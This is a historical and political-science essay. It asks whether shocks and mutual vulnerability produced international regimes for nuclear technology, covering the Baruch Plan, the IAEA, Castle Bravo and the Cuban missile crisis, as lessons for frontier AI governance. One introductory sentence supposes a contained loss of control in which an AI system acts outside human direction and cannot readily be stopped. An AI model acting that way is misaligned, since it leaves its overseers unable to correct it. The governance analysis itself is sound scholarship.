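# How near-misses and mutual vulnerability shaped international regimes for dangerous technologies

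## Regimes, near-misses and mutual vulnerability

States govern several dangerous technologies through international institutions that have lasted for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. A 1972 treaty bans biological weapons, and under the 1987 Montreal Protocol states have given up almost all ozone-depleting chemicals. Other dangers have led to far fewer lasting arrangements. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, but Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that it produced few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

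Fear is a familiar explanation for why some dangers produced lasting institutions and others did not. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and within a year they had agreed on a direct line between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by that autumn states had adopted two new conventions on nuclear accidents. Another explanation, often given alongside the first, is that the parties had little choice but to cooperate, because each could destroy the other or all of them stood to suffer from the same accident.

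Both answers now matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Chatham House thinks it will probably take a significant disruption to end the deadlock over global AI governance. Many specialists also expect a visible accident to get governments to act where argument has not. One example would be a contained loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Waiting for such an accident is at least a plan if the history supports these expectations, but it is a poor plan if institutions came mostly from work that people had done beforehand.

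### What counts as a regime, and what counts as a near-miss

An international regime is the rules, procedures and bodies by which states govern a matter between them, with or without a treaty. Most scholars start from Stephen Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which defines a regime as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Principles are shared beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, and rules are specific orders and prohibitions. States can change the rules and procedures within a regime, but they end or replace it if they abandon its norms. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but they leave its norm intact because they act secretly, whereas the seizure of American diplomats in Iran challenged the norm itself.

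A regime is also more than a bargain of convenience. During the Korean War the belligerents left certain sanctuaries unbombed. Robert Jervis, as Krasner reports, does not call this a regime, because the restraint rested on short-term calculation and behaviour changed when interests and power did. A signed text is not enough either, since a regime is a dead letter if nobody expects states to follow its written rules. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn 1995) lists three signs that a regime is in effect, all of which the ozone regime shows: clear violations are exceptional, injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and violators do not deny that the rules exist.

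Crisis, near-miss and disaster also have distinct meanings here. A crisis is a period of acute danger that leaders recognise at the time and must act on quickly, whether or not it ends in harm. A near-miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, because of chance or late correction. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was both. The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was a near-miss but not a crisis, because the duty officer judged that the early-warning equipment was reporting missiles that did not exist before the country's leaders faced any decision. A disaster causes actual harm. Chernobyl was a disaster because it spread fallout across Europe, whereas the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released very little radioactivity.

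A danger that Washington did not yet know of in 1963 cannot explain what it signed that year. Toton and Scouras (2019) record that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1962, said the world had come "within a hair breadth of nuclear war" when he learned in the 1990s what the Soviet Union had managed to place in Cuba. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, warns that the list of known nuclear close calls will remain biased and incomplete because governments keep the data classified. Near-misses that led to no agreement are probably the most likely to be missing, which would make near-misses look more effective at producing regimes than they were.

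Regimes are rarer in security than in trade or finance. Jervis (1982), in *Security regimes*, argues that this is because security concerns are inherently competitive, there is little room for error, and a state has trouble judging how much security it has or needs. He finds at least one working example in the Concert of Europe, under which the great powers of the nineteenth century held back because they expected the others to do the same. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, finds that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relationship during the Cold War. Partial regimes based on mutual vulnerability did constrain them on particular matters.

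### Two kinds of mutual vulnerability

Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can gravely harm the other, or the same accident can harm both, and neither can protect itself alone. The first case is deterrence, where the harm comes from a rival's deliberate act. Each nuclear superpower acquired a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack, so neither could expect to attack and escape ruin. The second is a shared hazard, such as a reactor fire upwind or an escaped pathogen, where the harm comes from anyone's mistake, including the state's own.

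In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains when rivals are likely to restrain themselves. He starts from the security dilemma, in which policies that make one state more secure tend to make others less secure. Cooperation becomes more likely when mutual rivalry does more harm and mutual restraint brings more benefit, when a state gains less by exploiting its rival and loses less by being exploited, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

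In this simple illustration, two states each choose whether to restrain a dangerous programme or race ahead with it. The figures are invented and show the value of each outcome to one state. Its rival faces the same choices and values.

| What the two states do | Cheap rivalry | Deterrence: a two-sided race is costly | Shared hazard: each racing programme endangers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
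| This state races, the other restrains | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Both race | 6 | 1 | −2 |
| This state restrains, the other races | 0 | 0 | −4 |

When rivalry does little harm, two states deciding whether to race face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 10 instead of 8 if its rival holds back, and 6 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 6 each, though each would have got 8 if both had held back.

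Mutual restraint can become stable if the game is repeated. Suppose each side restrains itself as long as the other does, and races for ever after a breach. A breach then gains 2 points once (10 instead of 8) and loses 2 points in every later round (6 instead of 8). Restraint is the better choice only if the parties can expect at least one later round on average, which requires at least a 50 per cent chance, after each round, that the game continues. Now suppose rivalry becomes more damaging, so that a two-sided race is worth 1 instead of 6. A breach still gains 2 points, but it loses 7 in every later round, so mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of another round reaches about 22 per cent. The threshold falls because the states have more to lose from a renewed race, even though they are no friendlier than before.

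The shared hazard changes the payoffs in another way, because each racing programme carries an accident risk that lowers each state's payoff by 4 points. A state that races alone now gets 6 (10 less 4), compared with 8 under joint restraint. Restraint is therefore stable even in a single round, provided that each side expects it of the other. A state that expects its rival to race will still race too, since it gets −2 by racing and −4 by showing restraint.

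These differences affect what kind of regime the parties need. Under deterrence, a state would still gain by escaping its own exposure, through a better defence or a hidden programme, while its rival stayed exposed. Limits on weapons therefore depend heavily on verification, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement. In a shared hazard, each state gains when its rival's programme becomes safer, so it has a selfish reason to pass on warnings and safety methods. It mainly lacks assurance about the other side. Some of that assurance can come from confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification or a direct line that reduce misunderstanding without limiting the technology.

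More vulnerability does not always help. If a two-sided race becomes so ruinous that a state would do better to give way (in the table, anything below 0 under deterrence), the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A threat to answer racing with racing is then harder to believe, and a state may try to win by committing itself first. Krasner reports Arthur Stein's argument that regimes can matter here, since independent action could end in disaster for both. But the vulnerability that gives states a motive for rules also tempts them to brinkmanship. Real cases mix the two kinds of vulnerability. Nuclear arsenals deter, but a false alarm on either side also endangers both countries.

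### How a shock could build an institution

States may have an incentive to act for years before they do. The usual explanation for the timing is the focusing event, a sudden, visible shock that draws public and political attention to a problem. A shock may also change what leaders believe about the danger, weaken opponents of a measure by making the harm of inaction plain, and create enough urgency for officials to overcome the usual vetoes. Chatham House describes similar effects and adds that they fade as attention shifts and interests become entrenched again.

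Each mechanism should leave its own evidence. If beliefs changed, leaders' private papers should show them reasoning differently afterwards about the same facts. Even then, other explanations may also fit, so anyone who credits a crisis with changing minds has to consider them. *Back from the Brink*, Stephen Weil's (2011) undergraduate thesis on Nikita Khrushchev, does this by comparing theories of learning with explanations such as the balance of nuclear forces and the state of Soviet relations with China. Regimes can also change beliefs, since officials may come to see a danger in the same way because they have spent years in the same negotiations. Nye found different degrees of learning in five areas of the nuclear relationship, including proliferation and the control of weapons, and argues that learning both shapes regimes and is shaped by them.

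The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of why some shocks change policy and others fade. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people recognise, worked-out solutions, and politics (the public mood, who holds office and how interest groups align). When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and people who have been waiting with a proposal can get it through. Kingdon based this model on domestic policy in the United States. Its conditions are harder to meet internationally, because the politics have to be favourable in several countries at once.

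On this account, a shock acts mainly on the problem stream and may shift the politics, but someone still has to write a treaty or set up a body to negotiate one. Ian Rowlands's thesis on ozone depletion and global warming, *International Regime Formation*, similarly distinguishes the preconditions for a regime from the catalysts that start it. In response to the 2008 financial crisis, for example, governments turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks in the world's banking system. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but led to minimal international governance. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or prepared mechanisms.

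The paper argues that contested origins, politicised expertise and the chance to blame particular actors explain the COVID-19 failure, and that shocks that hurt all major powers equally are more promising. Chernobyl doesn't fit this well. The conventions followed within months, even though everyone soon knew whose reactor it was and the fallout did not affect the great powers evenly, so equal harm may help without being necessary.

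### Three claims to test

The historical cases can test three claims. The first is that states build regimes for dangerous technologies only after a shock has frightened them. This claim would gain support if every lasting regime followed a shock that leaders knew about, and if stalled proposals moved forward soon after the shock. One clear case of a regime that formed without such a shock would refute it. Levy and colleagues would expect to find such a case, because they argue that regimes form along several different tracks and that the search for necessary conditions is likely to be frustrating and relatively fruitless.

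Negotiations on a regime commonly run for two decades or more, as they did for Antarctica and the northern fur seal, so some alarming event will nearly always occur shortly before the signing. Evidence that a shock helped produce a regime must therefore come from the participants' own reasoning as well as from the timing. Outside events can also hinder negotiations. The outbreak of war in 1914 stopped talks on the Svalbard archipelago for six years, and the regime that states finally created was radically different from the one they had discussed before the war.

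It is already hard to maintain that a shock is sufficient after COVID-19 and WannaCry. A more modest claim is that a shock is enough when a proposal, a forum and willing governments are in place. The best test would compare pairs of cases with shocks of similar size but unequal preparation. If the unprepared case produced a strong regime as fast as the prepared one, preparation would matter less than Kingdon's model implies. If governments in the prepared case would have reached agreement anyway, the shock mattered less. But the preparation has to be datable to before the shock, because it is circular to infer that the politics were favourable from the fact that a treaty followed.

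The strength of the first agreement can also be a misleading guide to how strong a regime will become. Levy and colleagues found that the initial response to ozone depletion was grossly inadequate and that the regime grew stronger as knowledge improved. Many environmental regimes plan for this by starting with a framework convention, which sets general duties and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. A weak agreement signed soon after a disaster may therefore fail or lead to a stronger one, and the outcome becomes clear only in the years that follow.

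The remaining claim is that mutual vulnerability sustains a regime. If so, a regime should outlast bad relations while the parties remain vulnerable, and weaken when one of them escapes that vulnerability or believes it can. A regime that collapsed while every party was still vulnerable would count against the claim, as would one that flourished after the vulnerability had ended.

Relations between East and West deteriorated between 1979 and 1984, but Levy and colleagues report that neither the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons nor the one on incidents at sea suffered seriously. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both sides remained as exposed to nuclear war as before, so we can learn little from the period about what happens when exposure changes. Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe, which had not become a regime, did suffer in those years. A war there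 would have been ruinous for both sides, so mutual vulnerability was evidently not enough to protect the measures.

The regimes themselves may have helped sustain cooperation. Robert Keohane's *The demand for international regimes* (1982) treats institutionalised cooperation as what needs explaining in a world where conflict may be the rule. He later argued that regimes persist because they provide information, steady expectations and make future dealings more certain. Susan Strange, the sceptic in Krasner's volume, held that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. If she is right, cooperation depends entirely on mutual vulnerability, and the regime merely reflects that vulnerability.

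A more recent study of arms control at the end of the Cold War, *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), questions whether the superpowers' interest in stability was mutual. The preamble of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear forces, describes stronger strategic stability as being in both sides' interests. According to the study, each government used its own version of stability to legitimise and advance its own agenda. If that pattern holds more widely, a treaty's language of common danger is poor evidence that common danger sustained it, and evidence of what each side hoped to gain has to come from the negotiating record.

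A shock can also end a regime. Oran Young (1989) notes in *The politics of international regime formation* that crises may affect the upkeep of existing regimes differently from the creation of new ones. His example is the fur seal treaty. Seal numbers fell sharply in the 1980s, and many American animal-rights advocates concluded that the regime could not cope. The United States then refused to ratify the protocol that would have extended it, which has been widely attributed to the decline in seals and the advocates' loss of confidence in the regime.

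## Atomic energy from 1945 to 1957: the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year and left no government in doubt about the weapon's effects. By June 1946 the United Nations had a commission to negotiate over atomic energy, and the United States had presented it with a detailed plan. The negotiations failed. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, came out of a different negotiation and had far smaller powers than the American plan had proposed.

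Some planning for international control began before the bomb was used. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urged Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but he had mainly led the president to wonder whether he was a security risk. In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested international inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that most of this early thinking lacked detail and included little about how Moscow would respond.

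In December 1945, soon after the bomb became public, Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created it the next month in its first resolution. Its members were the states on the Security Council, plus Canada.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Washington still needed a plan to put before the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to write one. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, was the group's physicist, and the other three members were business executives. The group finished in just over seven weeks. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published the result as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians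 call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

The consultants started from a November 1945 declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada, which stated that atomic weapons brought destruction on a previously unknown scale, that there was no adequate defence against them, and that no nation could keep a monopoly. Barnard and colleagues thought the last point was the most controversial, but they accepted it. They added that the United States would be at a disadvantage in a world of many atomic powers because it was reluctant to strike first. In effect, they forecast mutual vulnerability and asked their government to act before it arrived.

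The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner intended. The report proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every uranium mine and run every activity with military uses, including research on explosives. States could operate power reactors under the authority's licence, with fuel it supplied. A national enrichment plant would then be a breach whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also spread its own plants among several countries, so no single state could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

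Part of this rested on the hope that reactor fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another isotope, so that it could not easily be used in a bomb. The consultants conceded that a capable state might reverse the process. Critics raised doubts almost at once. By 9 April, twelve days after the report became public, Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, had already called scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing offered, according to a press release of that date (State Department, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946). Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative and note that history has not borne it out.

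The order of the steps was harder to settle. Acheson's committee envisaged at least four stages of disclosure. Other governments would first learn enough to judge whether the scheme could work, then most of the remaining science, then industrial methods, and finally how to build a bomb. The committee estimated that the first stage might shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year. Physical control would follow a similar order, from raw materials to industrial plants to explosives. The United States could go on making bombs in the meantime, and the committee left open when production would stop.

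### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and rewrote it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded with his own proposal.

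| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants with military uses | Only the authority may run them | The authority owns or manages them | States promise not to make weapons |
| First step | International control of raw materials | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
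| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later, unspecified stage | The United States gives them up only after control is working | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Penalties | None laid down; control relies on openness and early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each state punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | The veto stays |

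Baruch made the veto the centre of the dispute, although it mattered little. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and the only real sanction would be war, whatever the voting rules. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto was vital, so it was hard for him to give way.

The sequence of disclosure mattered much more. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union held only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. The United States could stop after the survey and keep its bombs, but Moscow could not take back what the surveyors had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden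 American veto. Acheson's committee had already put raw materials first and the secrets of the bomb last, but Baruch made the imbalance sharper and added the threat of punishment.

Gromyko's proposal, by contrast, favoured the Soviet Union. The United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months and rely on a Soviet promise, enforced by Soviet courts, not to build any in secret. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. By mid-1946 Washington was also negotiating for propaganda.

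On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to send the Security Council a report based on Baruch's plan. The majority meant little because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Council, and the abstentions were widely understood as a sign that it would. The talks continued until a Soviet veto in 1948 stopped the Council from endorsing the commission's work. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

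### Why control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure to have had more than enough causes, and they doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have rescued the negotiations. One cause was that the two powers were not vulnerable to each other in the same way. American bombers threatened Soviet cities, while the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and could not strike the American mainland. Its army, however, could overrun Western Europe. The United States had cut its own forces after the war and relied on the bomb to deter that army, so a ban would have removed its main counterweight while leaving the Soviet divisions in place.

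The consultants had warned that the monopoly would not last, but many officials thought it would last long enough. Groves wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". According to a popular joke in wartime Washington, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Leaders evidently responded less to a vulnerability that experts could foresee than to one they already felt.

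It is unclear whether real mutual vulnerability would have produced agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity in both nuclear and conventional forces among the circumstances that might have made control possible, though they regard it as a distant possibility. The years after 1949 offer some evidence that mutual vulnerability would not have been enough. The loss of the monopoly led Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb, and the two powers' combined stockpile grew from more than 100 weapons in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. But this is a weak test, because for much of that decade the Soviet Union could not be confident of reaching American cities.

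Stalin's intentions were at least as serious an obstacle. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of an all-out programme to build a bomb. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a bomb of his own. Hiroshima had alarmed both governments, but Stalin concluded from it that he needed the weapon.

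In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at RAND, the American research institute, that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The sequence of disclosure gave Moscow good reason to think so. But a fairer sequence might still not have won Soviet agreement, since Stalin had committed himself to a bomb before he saw any plan. Soviet archives might settle how much the terms mattered to him, but Zaidi and Dafoe had relatively little historical work on the Soviet side to draw on and concentrate on the American side.

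Verification would have been difficult even if both governments had wanted a deal. American planners needed enough access to be sure that there was no hidden Soviet programme. Soviet leaders regarded that much access as a danger in itself, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on principle. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Secrecy added to the difficulty in the United States, where much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that a treaty might give away. Scientists repeatedly explained, with little effect, that the basic science was already public and that the hard part of building a bomb was industrial.

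American domestic politics took time and expertise away from the negotiations. Baruch's appointment was acceptable to Congress, but it pushed aside the people who knew most about the subject, and Truman soon regretted it. Meanwhile, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the country's atomic programme. The historian Barton Bernstein found that scientists spent far more effort in 1946 on that fight than on examining the plans for international control. These failings weakened the American proposal, but they can hardly have decided the outcome, because Stalin was already building a bomb.

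US-Soviet relations had worsened before the plan existed. In February and March 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the diplomat George Kennan sent his long telegram from Moscow about Soviet hostility, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past a deadline to leave, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The consultants signed their report on 16 March. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was clear and a detailed solution was nearly ready, but the politics were unfavourable in both Washington and Moscow.

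### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

By 1953 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly to protect. Britain had tested a bomb in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded its first hydrogen device, with a yield of about ten megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Stalin died in March 1953, and in August the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that drew part of its power from fusion. Other countries were starting reactor programmes, and refusing to help them would only delay them.

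In his Atoms for Peace speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower described the growth of the American arsenal and warned that even a great superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. He proposed that the atomic powers hand over some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it safely and make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. He said the powers could start this way without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue that had stalled the 1946 talks.

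Eisenhower was privately motivated by competition as well as fear. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give the agency two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet government made the same calculation. At first it insisted that the powers renounce atomic weapons before anything else, and its diplomats warned that reactors for peaceful use would also produce material for bombs. The United States began drafting the agency's statute with its allies and the main uranium suppliers. The Soviet Union joined the drafting group in 1956, along with India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, probably in part because it did not want the United States to run the agency alone.

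Under the bargain that emerged, countries without the technology would get training, equipment and nuclear material. In return they would accept safeguards, which were accounts and inspections to check that they did not use the help for weapons. India's chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected that the burden would fall on countries that needed help while those with bombs escaped it. The hardest argument was over plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. The final text allowed a state to keep the plutonium it needed for peaceful work and let the agency demand only the excess.

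Eighty-one states unanimously approved the agency's Statute on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising began. Soviet troops crushed it within weeks, but ratifications went ahead and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute gave the agency strong rights, but only in the narrow area where safeguards applied. There, the agency could examine the design of a plant, require records, and send inspectors with access at all times to places, data and people. If a state cheated, the agency's Board could cut off help, ask for its materials back and report the matter to the Security Council, where permanent members could still veto action.

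Those rights covered only projects that the agency assisted and others that states chose to place under its safeguards. A member could build a reactor or a bomb on its own without breaking the Statute. The agency owned no mines and had no authority over any state's arsenal. The stockpile that Eisenhower had imagined never became important either, because the United States and other suppliers mostly supplied customers directly. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tonnes of natural uranium it supplied to Japan. Its inspectors gained a much larger role only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

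These limits help explain why the agency could exist. The Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors and the United States did not have to give up any bombs, so neither had to trust the other with its security. In 1957 the two powers shared an interest in influencing other countries' programmes and some interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small. The agency's founding did not depend on a secure balance of terror, which came later.

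### Did the IAEA come out of Hiroshima?

The bombing of Hiroshima was followed by wide alarm in 1945 and 1946, but not by a unified response. Governments put forward two incompatible plans, the Soviet Union pursued its own bomb, and the first negotiation after the bombing ended without creating an agency. People still often describe the IAEA as the world's answer to Hiroshima, and a version of this claim appears in the debate over an "IAEA for AI". Hatz reports that several critics contrast today's disagreement about AI risks with what they see as a unified response to the bombing.

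Hiroshima convinced governments that atomic energy needed some international oversight, and the 1946 talks made the idea of an international body that held nuclear material familiar. The shock of the bombing explains the demand for an agency much better than it explains the IAEA's date or powers. If it had been the main cause, we would expect an institution soon after 1945, when the memory was fresh and a plan was ready. The IAEA came nearly twelve years later, after the American monopoly had ended and a new proposal had offered most countries something they wanted.

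### Castle Bravo and the demand for a test ban

A shock with a more direct political effect came on 1 March 1954, less than three months after Eisenhower's speech, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had expected a yield of 5 or 6 megatons (accounts differ), but it yielded 15. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had assumed would stay almost inert. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced extra tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

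The fallout spread over inhabited islands, and the Americans had to evacuate more than 200 Marshall Islanders. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Lewis Strauss, the head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the zone. He also said that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city.

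India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing on 2 April. In Japan, where people feared contaminated fish, a petition against nuclear weapons had collected more than 30 million signatures by the summer of 1955. That July, Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists including Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war, which led to the Pugwash conferences of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The UN set up a scientific committee on radiation at the end of the year. Adlai Stevenson campaigned for a halt to hydrogen-bomb tests in his unsuccessful run for the American presidency in 1956.

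Fallout from nuclear tests could harm countries that were no one's enemy, which gave states without nuclear weapons a direct reason to object. A test ban was also much simpler than the plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It did not require an international authority to own the world's uranium mines, and other countries could detect many atmospheric explosions from abroad, as the United States had done in 1949 when its aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet test. But the three nuclear powers still wanted better weapons, and they disagreed about how to check for underground explosions. They suspended testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and a treaty banning most tests followed only in 1963.

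## The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the 1963 test ban

By the summer of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed better communications between their leaders, and they and Britain had been negotiating a test ban for almost four years. Neither effort produced an agreement until after the Cuban missile crisis that October, which is now the standard example of a near-miss that led to institutions. The records provide good evidence that the crisis led to the hotline, but weaker evidence that it led to the test ban.

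### Thirteen days of slow messages

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He announced the discovery on 22 October, ordered a naval blockade and prepared forces for an attack. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to take American missiles out of Turkey. The danger lasted longer than these famous thirteen days. *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) counts 59 days, because Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba, undetected by American intelligence, from 4 October to 1 December. It was published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records.

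Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct way to reach each other. Messages went over ordinary commercial lines to the embassies, and coding, decoding and translation took hours, according to a 1963 *New York Times* article quoted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007). On 26 October Khrushchev offered in a private letter to stop shipping weapons to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. A messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). According to the official time stamps in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), it reached the White House at 9:15 that evening, about eleven and a half hours later. Popular accounts such as *In Case of Emergency, the Washington-Moscow Hotline Turns 50* (2013) put the delay at more than 12 hours.

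The next morning Khrushchev broadcast a second letter, which added a demand that the Americans remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers now had conflicting terms and spent part of a meeting trying to work out which message had come first.

Both leaders improvised to save time. The White House gave Kennedy's reply to Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. Khrushchev announced his acceptance over the radio on 28 October, and Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him. Miller (2024), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, describes the diplomatic channels as far too slow and formal for an age of nuclear missiles. But slowness was only part of the problem. Khrushchev's two letters conflicted because he had increased his demands overnight, and a faster line would not have resolved that conflict.

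### What leaders knew on 27 October

On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The same day another U-2, flown by Captain Charles Maultsby, strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. In a letter to Kennedy the next day, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev asked whether Soviet forces might not easily have mistaken the intruding plane for a nuclear bomber.

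The Kennedys were already voicing a fear of losing control during the crisis. On the evening of the 27th, the president's brother Robert warned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the situation "might get out of control, with irreversible consequences", according to Dobrynin's cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Robert Kennedy may have exaggerated to hurry Moscow. But in Kennedy's reply to Chairman Khrushchev (1962), sent on 28 October after the two sides had reached a bargain, the president also wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable". He expressed regret for Maultsby's flight and asked that the two governments give priority to a test ban.

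Neither man mentioned what happened aboard the submarine B-59, now probably the best-known near-miss of the crisis. B-59 was one of four Soviet diesel submarines on their way to Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships had tracked it and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. When it came up that night to charge its batteries, American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired their cannon nearby. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway down. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He calmed Savitsky, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

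This version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and told the story in a 2012 interview. The National Security Archive (2022) points out that none of the men who reported the order had witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had witnessed it, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he left out his own role and suggested only what the captain might have done by instinct. The outline is credible, but the details are less certain than most retellings imply.

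During the crisis, the US Navy did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The submarine commanders' report to Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident on B-59, so Soviet leaders probably did not know how close Savitsky had come to firing one either. A Russian journalist published the story in 1995, and it became widely known after a conference in Havana in 2002.

| Danger | Washington in 1962 | Moscow in 1962 |
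|---|---|---|
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Knew the same day | Knew |
| U-2 astray over Soviet territory | Knew the same day | Knew, and protested |
| Nuclear warheads in Cuba | Never detected them | Knew |
| Captain's call for the nuclear torpedo on B-59 | Did not know | Probably did not know |

The submarine incident is good evidence of how dangerous the crisis was, but it cannot have persuaded either government to negotiate. The Americans who proposed a hotline that December were reacting to slow messages, two U-2 incidents and a sense that they had nearly lost control of events. Khrushchev had more reason for alarm, since he knew an American invasion force might face nuclear weapons.

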